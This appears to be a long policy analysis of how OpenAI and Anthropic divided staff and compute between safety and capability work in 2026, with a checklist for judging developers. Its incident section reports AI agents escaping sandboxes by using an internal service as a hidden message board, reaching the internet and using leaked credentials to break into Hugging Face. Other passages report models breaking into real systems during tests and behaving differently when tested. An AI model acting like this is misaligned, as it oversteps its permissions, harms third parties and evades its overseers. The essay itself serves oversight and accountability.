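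SB 53 could make a voluntary allocation binding, because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If a company committed in its framework to give safety at least 10% of research compute, giving less would break the law. The company could still lower the minimum, but for a significant change it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that announced a 20% allocation for its safety team while giving it 2% might therefore break the law, even if the announcement appeared only in a blog post.

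It matters which document contains the promise. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. This lets the company aim higher in the voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. Employees who want a lasting minimum for safety staff or compute should therefore try to get it into the compliance framework. Company lawyers will probably resist any number there, so employees may at first get only a low minimum that the company is sure it can meet.

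## Moving staff and compute to safety after an incident

Legal duties and published minimums change a company's budget slowly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved staff and chips to safety work within weeks, after its models broke into another company's systems. Anthropic announced its own transfers in November and said no incident had prompted them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. In July, several models got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the damage came from a research model that the company never planned to release.

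The sandboxes had no internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software. Starting in May, AI agents in training found that they could leave files there for one another, which turned the service into a message board. They also found a way to make the service contact the internet for them. OpenAI rebuilt the service after it crashed in early July, which wiped the board, but by 8 July the agents had made another.

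The agents were working on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Almost all the problems that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that were stuck searched for answers online. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed, and over the next two days agents used previously unknown software flaws to gain administrator-level access to several of the company's server clusters. Most of them already had the answers by then, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found them.

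OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software controls around ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test.

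So OpenAI needed to extend its protections to internal work more than it needed new ideas. That required engineers, and chips to run the protections on. It needed both before research could continue normally, because another test of a strong hacking model might have ended the same way. Capability researchers who wanted to train their next model therefore also had a reason to want the security work finished.

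The two main reasons for OpenAI's new safeguards were the attack and the possible hacking abilities of its Astra model. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the attack had made them more urgent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### What OpenAI moved

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, not all research. Some jobs restarted fairly quickly under tighter controls, but the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned was still on hold in late August. Greg Brockman said on a Bloomberg podcast that the company had slowed several runs and gone through a very painful reset of many of its processes, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026).

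OpenAI wrote in its August account of the attack that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", but didn't say how many. Brockman has reportedly said that a quarter of the production engineers moved to security, and Mark Chen that 5% to 10% of compute moved from training new models to safety. Both figures are secondhand, and we can't convert them into numbers of people or chips without the totals. The 5% to 10% could be a share of all OpenAI's compute, which would make the transfer very large, or a share of the compute for training new models. In the second case, if such training used 30% of the total, only 1.5% to 3% of OpenAI's compute moved.

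Chen is at least well placed to know, because Brockman said he leaves decisions about where research compute goes to Chen or Jakub Pachocki. Brockman called compute allocation the hardest problem at OpenAI and said he does as little of it as possible.

A developer could truthfully announce a big shift of compute to safety even if most of it went to monitoring capability research and its alignment researchers got little more than before. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman said that much of the compute OpenAI had moved went to its new monitoring systems as well as to alignment research. Monitoring adds about a fifth to the inference compute of the jobs it covers, so it automatically uses more compute as OpenAI runs more of those jobs, whereas an alignment team has to ask for more each time.

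Experts whom Fortune consulted in early August estimated that the compute for the investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. The delays probably cost OpenAI far more, but it hasn't published a figure.

### Where Astra's chips went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, has the best measurements of what happened to the company's compute. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

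OpenAI didn't publish the number of chips, but the percentages are enough to work out their proportions. Let A be Astra's allocation before the restriction and O the allocation of all the other models in the data. The chips that other models gained were 85% of the chips that Astra lost, so

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A.

This gives O = 2.9 × A. The other models had already been using almost three times as much compute as Astra, so a modest percentage rise for them could absorb most of what Astra lost. If Astra started with 100 units, the figures are:

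| | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2.3% |

Astra's share of the total fell from about 25% to 11%, while the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI says this fits reports from its researchers that they found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

These proportions come from an unusual fortnight, because reinforcement learning had already dropped sharply after OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July. Astra would probably have had a larger share in a normal week. The data also leave out the initial training of models and the chips that serve customers.

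OpenAI's figures don't show how much compute went to safety, because OpenAI sorted the chips by model and not by purpose. When a restriction frees some chips, the managers who allocate compute will normally give them to the next project on their list. OpenAI's list ranks about 300 research projects, most of them presumably aimed at making models more capable. A safety team gets the chips only if it has an experiment ready to run and a manager ranks that experiment above the other projects waiting. Capability teams nearly always have something ready, since they can run a larger version of a recent experiment.

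Safety testing may even have had less compute that week. OpenAI says that most of the Astra compute in the data between 20 July and 6 August went to testing its safety and security improvements. If that was also true of the last week before the restriction, those tests were using more than 50 of Astra's 100 units. A week later, Astra had only 41 units in total. Even if all 41 went to safety tests, the tests had less compute than before, unless some had moved to other models. That wouldn't necessarily be a loss for safety, because some of the tests may have finished. But the restriction clearly didn't move Astra's compute to safety work by itself.

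The restriction could still have reduced the danger. It was meant to stop OpenAI from running a model with possibly critical hacking abilities on systems that might not contain it, and training weaker models on the same chips is presumably less risky. But it did little to slow the company's research as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that this happened at a company that wanted the restriction to work. A developer that resented a regulator's restriction would have even less reason to leave its chips idle.

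To move compute to safety, a developer also has to decide where the freed chips go. It could give safety teams priority on them for eight weeks and use whatever those teams can't use to serve customers. The 59 units that Astra lost were about 15% of the compute in OpenAI's data. Safety teams probably couldn't have used all of that well at a few days' notice. They could use more of it if they kept a list of experiments that needed only chips to run.

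### Anthropic's pause, delay and transfers

Anthropic began moving product engineers to security work before the summer's incidents, and has moved about 150 since April, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In mid-August it said it wouldn't need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

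In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, citing two main reasons, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to develop more advanced AI. He said a slower pace would let companies put more resources into alignment, testing, understanding how models work inside, and running their operations well, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

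In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company can set an example that others follow but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

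The company's main concession was to delay its next model's initial training by at least six weeks. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, though one day's price is weak evidence of what they thought about the delay.

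Amodei also announced two groups of staff transfers. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training (a model's initial training) and inference teams. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical team leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes this second group as technical staff.

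If "dozens" means about 50, the two groups total at least 150 people, or almost 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at the end of September. That would be a large addition to its safety teams, even if they already had 400 people. An outside estimate in March put Anthropic's full-time safety staff at 119, though the company says it had more.

Anthropic gives up less by transferring pre-training staff to safety now than it would at other times, because it has postponed the work many of them would have been doing. Their old managers will want them back in January if the training run starts on schedule.

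Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model more capable than any before it. During that period, nobody may use the model for research on making future models stronger, but staff may use it for security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Safety researchers would therefore have the new model to themselves for up to two weeks, which would give them a scarce resource without moving any staff. If clearance takes ten days, they would have only four. Capability researchers could continue with the previous model, just as OpenAI's researchers continued with models other than Astra.

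### What emergency transfers can and can't do

The best argument for moving existing staff to safety work is that it is faster than hiring. A new employee has to find the job, pass interviews and often work out a notice period at another company, while an engineer from another team already has access to the systems and knows whom to ask about them.

Some transferred staff may also suit the work better than anyone the company could hire. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the summer's trouble to their reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error. A model rewarded for cheating on such a task tends to cheat again. The engineers who build these environments are well placed to find the faulty ones, and inference engineers know how to run a monitor on every token without slowing a model too much.

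New arrivals need training, which takes up their experienced colleagues' time. Suppose that for the first four weeks a transferred engineer works at 40% of full speed and uses 30% of an experienced colleague's time. The safety team gains only a tenth of a person until week five. If the engineer goes back after six weeks, the safety team has gained 2.4 weeks of work and the engineer's old team has lost six. If the engineer stays for 26 weeks, the safety team gains 22.4. These numbers are invented, but a short transfer would look inefficient under most realistic ones. Short transfers are most useful for jobs that need little training, such as fixing known security faults.

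More than 100 people would also need at least 13 managers, at eight people per manager, and an alignment team of 40 is unlikely to have 13 to spare. Anthropic's decision to move senior technical leaders is therefore encouraging, because they can run new groups themselves. It also eases the worry that a manager told to give up five people will choose the five who are easiest to spare.

Transferred staff also need compute, and more of it than they would have a year ago. OpenAI says that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at the prices customers pay, and that each of the top tenth was using more than $7,000. A hundred transferred engineers would need more than $60,000 of inference a day to match the median researcher and more than $700,000 to match the top tenth. If the budget for their agents stays with their old team, they will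 be able to do much less on the safety team than they did before.

Emergency transfers tend to favour security over alignment research, because security work is easier to divide and measure. Anthropic says it has found and fixed roughly 18,000 security faults in its internal systems. A manager can divide that many faults among engineers with no background in safety and count how many they fix each week, but can't divide up the question of whether a future model will deceive its overseers in the same way. Security may well have been the right priority in the summer of 2026, when models were escaping from their sandboxes. But a developer that announces it has moved 100 people to safety may have moved all of them to security.

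Both companies also gave some attention to alignment. OpenAI says it is building training tasks that reward a model for stopping safely when a problem is impossible and teach it to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Much of OpenAI's new work deals with behaviour that contributed to the July attack, which is sensible, but the company acknowledges that the next incident may be different. Anthropic is improving its training data and environments to make its models better aligned.

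Emergency transfers also come late. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with the crash in July didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Assigning a few engineers and monitors in early June might have prevented the attack, at a tiny fraction of the cost of what followed. If executives move resources only after an accident, a team that missed a danger gets more resources, while a safety team that spots one early has to compete for chips as usual.

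Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei partly agrees. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as "a complete solution". A developer could make its transfers more predictable by deciding in advance which events would trigger one, how many people and chips would move, and who could send them back.

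### How to tell whether a transfer lasted

An announcement shows how many people a company intends to move. To show that the move lasted, a developer could publish:

- how many of the transferred staff still work full time on safety after three, six and twelve months, with security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards counted separately;
- whether the safety teams' permanent staff budget rose, or whether the newcomers are on loan from teams that still hold their posts;
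- who rates their performance and decides their promotion;
- how much compute each kind of safety work used before the incident, during the emergency and after the restrictions ended;
- how many safety staff left or moved to other work in the same period, since 100 arrivals add little if 80 people leave;
- whether staff stayed in their new jobs when the next large training run began.

Anthropic could publish the last of these figures early in 2027. If 150 people moved and 120 were still working on safety three months after pre-training began, the transfer would look like a lasting change in how the company divides its staff. If only 30 were still doing so, most of the transfer would have been temporary, lasting only for the delay, though the people who went back might still build safer training environments than before.

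## Judging whether the split weakened oversight

Moving people or chips between safety and other work changes the risk from a developer's models only if it changes what staff notice or can stop. The worry about a small safety share is that teams with too few people or too little compute would run shorter or narrower tests, monitor less of what models do, or take longer to investigate incidents. They could then miss a problem, and the developer could release or keep running a model that it would otherwise have stopped. Each of these steps can also have causes other than a small safety share.

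| Step | What would confirm it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety has less to work with | Dated staff and compute figures, divided by the number of models to check | Better tools, or a change in what the company calls safety |
| Tests get shorter or narrower | A test plan with items cut for lack of staff or chips | Automation, a fixed launch date, or tests too dangerous to run |
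| Monitoring gets thinner | A refused request for compute to monitor more activity | Technical gaps, or nobody thinking to switch a monitor on |
| Investigations get slower | A growing backlog of alerts that nobody has read | More incidents, harder cases, or poor records |
| Staff miss a problem | A test the team had cut finds the fault when someone runs it later | Staff knew about the problem but couldn't fix it, or no existing test could find it |

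The best evidence that the split weakened oversight would be a serious fault found by running a test that a team had dropped before launch for lack of staff. Developers keep their old models, so they could run such tests on the same model long after its launch.

How much a shorter test matters depends on how rare the fault is. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n test tasks is

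1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, a developer has a 95% chance of seeing it in 30,000 test tasks and a 63% chance in 10,000. If it appears once in 100 tasks, the developer is almost certain to find it with either number. A developer that cut its tests by two-thirds would therefore still catch the common faults, and several launches could pass before anyone noticed that it was missing more of the rare ones.

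### Testing time

The best-known evidence of shorter tests is from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing. OpenAI hoped to release o3 the following week, which left some testers less than a week for their checks. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

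OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had done the tests in a relatively short time with simple set-ups, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance out of the model.

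These accounts are good evidence that tests got shorter, but they attribute this to competition, not to a shrinking safety team. More testers could have run more checks in the same week, but they couldn't have reproduced a discovery that took two months of getting to know a model. The article also appeared before o3's release, so it couldn't show whether the shorter tests had missed anything.

In a July 2026 memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Mark Chen said demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence". Even if a safety team keeps all its people and chips, it has fewer of both for each model when there are more models to check.

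Some recent decisions are evidence against weakened oversight. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after internal tests, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. Anthropic tested its November models for longer than their predecessors.

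The number of days spent testing a model just before launch is also a worse measure of total testing than it was in 2025, because developers now do more testing at other times. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning, partly to decide whether to continue a run. The company also studies how models behave in real use and has AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour. A developer could therefore have months of evidence about a model before the final week of testing, although early tests can't cover whatever changes in the last stages of training.

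A developer may even run fewer tests out of caution. After its models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Anyone comparing its tests from before and after that decision would find a gap that had nothing to do with staff numbers.

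### David Robinson's account

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the company's culture was broken and that it was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

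Robinson's complaint about resources is more about which people OpenAI hires than how many. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as writing that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. OpenAI could hire such people without giving safety a larger share of its staff. He also told the interviewer Ezra Klein that the difficulty with alignment wasn't a lack of resources or effort, and that "we don't know how".

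Most of the essay is about OpenAI's habits. The company releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens its safeguards, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He blamed "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, agreed with him and said he regretted helping to spread the idea. Brundage objected to shipping models with known flaws when doing so speeds up the launch and teaches the company nothing. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment.

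Robinson thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. He said he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but that this was next to impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he's right, doubling the safety budget would achieve little by itself, because the extra staff would have no more power to slow a launch than he had.

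Habits and resources are harder to separate for redundancy, which Robinson wants most. In an NPR interview, which WBOI published as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compared AI with commercial flight, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks would catch the mistake. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of serious faults. A second, equally good reviewer working independently would cut the misses to 1% but double the staff time. If both reviewers rely on the same flawed test, the second adds almost nothing. A company that likes to move fast won't want to spend staff time on a second check that nearly always gives the same result as the first.

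OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was keeping its models' abilities within what it could control and secure, and that it slows down when necessary by stopping training runs or withholding models. According to Voice of Sikkim, he also pointed to tighter security for research and testing, more outside evaluation and better real-time monitoring. The cancelled release, days before the essay appeared, supports his claim about withholding models. His published reply doesn't address the lack of safety engineers from other industries. Joshua Achiam, who once led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called that criticism "substantial and correct".

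Robinson was well placed to know what went into the safety reports and how much time people had to write them. He is less of an authority on the technical work, since his job was to explain the models to the public and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he isn't a programmer. He hired a public relations firm before he spoke out, though he said that speaking out was his decision alone. OpenAI could check his most specific claim by counting the people on its safety teams who have worked in aviation, nuclear power or a similar field.

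### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

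Limited capabilities are a poor long-term defence at a company that is trying to make its models more capable. If the next model is much stronger, the same monitoring could leave a much larger risk.

The reviewers did not attribute any of those findings to a shortage of staff or compute. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, so they could judge how good the evidence was but had little chance of finding out why it wasn't better. Weak monitoring could come from a team with too few people, or from a large team that has the wrong priorities or faces an unsolved problem.

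Anthropic's explanation of its summer incidents points mainly to the last two. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both alignment problems in documents published with earlier models. Its tests had found them, so more testers wouldn't have helped much without a way to fix what they found.

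One of the incidents did go unnoticed for months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found this set in August while preparing material for METR.

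Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search used a lot of compute and presumably few people, which suggests Anthropic could have done it sooner if it had been willing to disclose later. To blame the missed incident on the safety team's budget, an investigator would need to find that someone had asked for the wider search and been refused. An outside review helped even before it began, because Anthropic found the gap while preparing for it.

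Anthropic also disclosed that one of its classifiers for dangerous content had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A routine check should catch a fault in far less than eleven months. The team may have been too small to do routine checks, or nobody may have been assigned this one. Work schedules and staff lists from those months could show which explanation is right.

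### What embedded evaluators can learn

Outsiders with access to a developer's internal systems are better able to trace a weakness to its cause. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies how models work inside.

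METR has already seen some of the relevant figures. For a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, it had access to internal data from mid-August to late October. The data included the compute used for each area of training, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Researchers with similar access could check Anthropic's statement that safety gets 6% of its research compute. They could also ask safety staff which chip requests managers had refused, and follow one launch from start to finish to see which planned tests were never run.

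What they can tell the public is more limited, and the terms have varied a great deal.

| Review in 2026 | What reviewers could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff | Only a broad public summary; reviewers couldn't disclose redactions |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact anything, but redacted nothing |
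| METR on Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR inside Anthropic, since October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
| OpenAI's four assessors, since November | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

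In the earliest and strictest of these arrangements, OpenAI received a full 61-page report on its monitoring system while the public got only the summary, The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Figures on allocation are among the most likely to be withheld. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. In METR's study of research speed, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted this. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),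 he wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". That is a reasonable ground for hiding training methods but a weak one for hiding a ratio, since a rival would learn almost nothing useful from a statement that, say, safety's share of research compute had fallen by a third since July.

Even redacted reviews can correct a company's account of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public report understated how fast Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

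Evaluators also hold back by choice. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it contested only some redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These are sensible rules for a risk assessment, but an evaluator following them might never publish a complaint from two engineers that their team was short of chips.

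Six independent researchers can't review everything at Anthropic, even with employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, whereas a large bank has whole teams of resident examiners. At OpenAI, an assessor whose agreed scope is how models work internally may never see a budget.

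An evaluator's independence can also depend on its funding. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, or about two days of its compute and infrastructure spending at the third-quarter rate. An evaluator with access to the accounts could check whether that money is new spending.

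### Reasons to doubt a simple link

OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026, and two months later it cancelled a major release because of alignment tests. This is some evidence that making safety teams less independent does not always weaken decisions, though the attack on Hugging Face may explain OpenAI's caution. It would be more informative to compare how often safety reviews delayed launches in the two years before the merger and the two years after.

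A small share of staff can also heavily restrict a commercial product. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's biological filters block so much legitimate science that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. He was defending his company's record, but customers can check the claim. A few people can maintain a working filter for millions of users.

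Automation further weakens the link between staff numbers and testing. Automated attackers can do in a day or two what took bug bounties weeks, so OpenAI's 2025 defence of its shorter tests looks stronger now. But a falling headcount is reassuring only if compute for safety work rises to replace the lost staff and the agents work at full effort. OpenAI found it couldn't assume such effort with GPT-6 Astra.

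More time and staff also do little when the tests are unreliable. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to check, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is checking. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But running them for another month wouldn't have shown how often a model ignores warnings in real use.

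If nobody knows how to solve alignment, as Robinson remarked, more resources can't guarantee a solution. But research on an unsolved problem still needs people and experiments, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas. A team without enough resources will probably take longer to find out which ideas fail.

### The Columbia inquiry

Investigators have documented a similar chain in detail at NASA, the US space agency. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

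The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA was also trying to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. Foam had come off on earlier flights that landed safely, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for images of the damaged area, but managers did not obtain them.

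NASA had safety staff whose job was to challenge decisions like that one. But they depended on the shuttle programme for resources and couldn't do detailed analysis of their own. Their representatives attended the important meetings and mostly went along with the conclusions. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

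The finding most relevant to AI developers is that the safety staff lacked both resources and independence. More analysts might not have helped if the programme could ignore them, and a right to object was of little use without analysis to support the objection. A safety team is in a similar position if its compute depends on the executive in charge of the next model.

The comparison with NASA fails in several ways. NASA's budget was shrinking, whereas frontier developers are growing so fast that a safety team can gain people every month and still fall behind. NASA had written requirements that the tank not shed debris that could damage the shuttle, and after the accident engineers fired foam at a wing panel and made a large hole in it. Nobody has an agreed specification for an aligned model or a comparable test of how a future model will behave. Unlike frontier developers, NASA also had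 no rival about to launch a better product.

The evidence also differs in quality. The board had a staff of more than 120, conducted over 200 formal interviews and examined some 30,000 documents. No one has investigated an AI developer that thoroughly. Accident inquiries also start from organisations that had an accident, so they can't show how many others under the same pressures never had one.

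### A checklist for judging a developer

- **Time to test.** How many days did testers have with the nearly final model, and which planned tests did they not finish? Look in the safety report published with the model, and compare it with the previous one.
- **Workload.** How many full-time safety staff are there for each model launched and each capability researcher? Use counts from at least two dates with the same definitions.
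- **Compute.** What share of research compute goes to safety, and has it risen or fallen? Anthropic's 6% for a week in July 2026 is a baseline for Anthropic only.
- **Monitoring.** What share of the models' internal activity do monitors cover, and how many planted violations do they catch? Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring, with evaluations and limitations.
- **Speed of discovery.** How long did each incident go unnoticed? Incident reports usually give both dates. For Anthropic's fourth break-in, the gap was about seven months.
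- **Authority.** How often has a safety review delayed or stopped a launch, and how often has an executive overruled one? The safety framework should name who decides, and the board's safety committee should have the numbers.
- **Independence.** Do the people who review a launch depend on the launching team for pay, promotion or chips? Check the organisation chart and who signs their performance reviews.
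- **Outside checks.** What could evaluators see, and what did the company remove from their report? Read the redaction statement before the findings.
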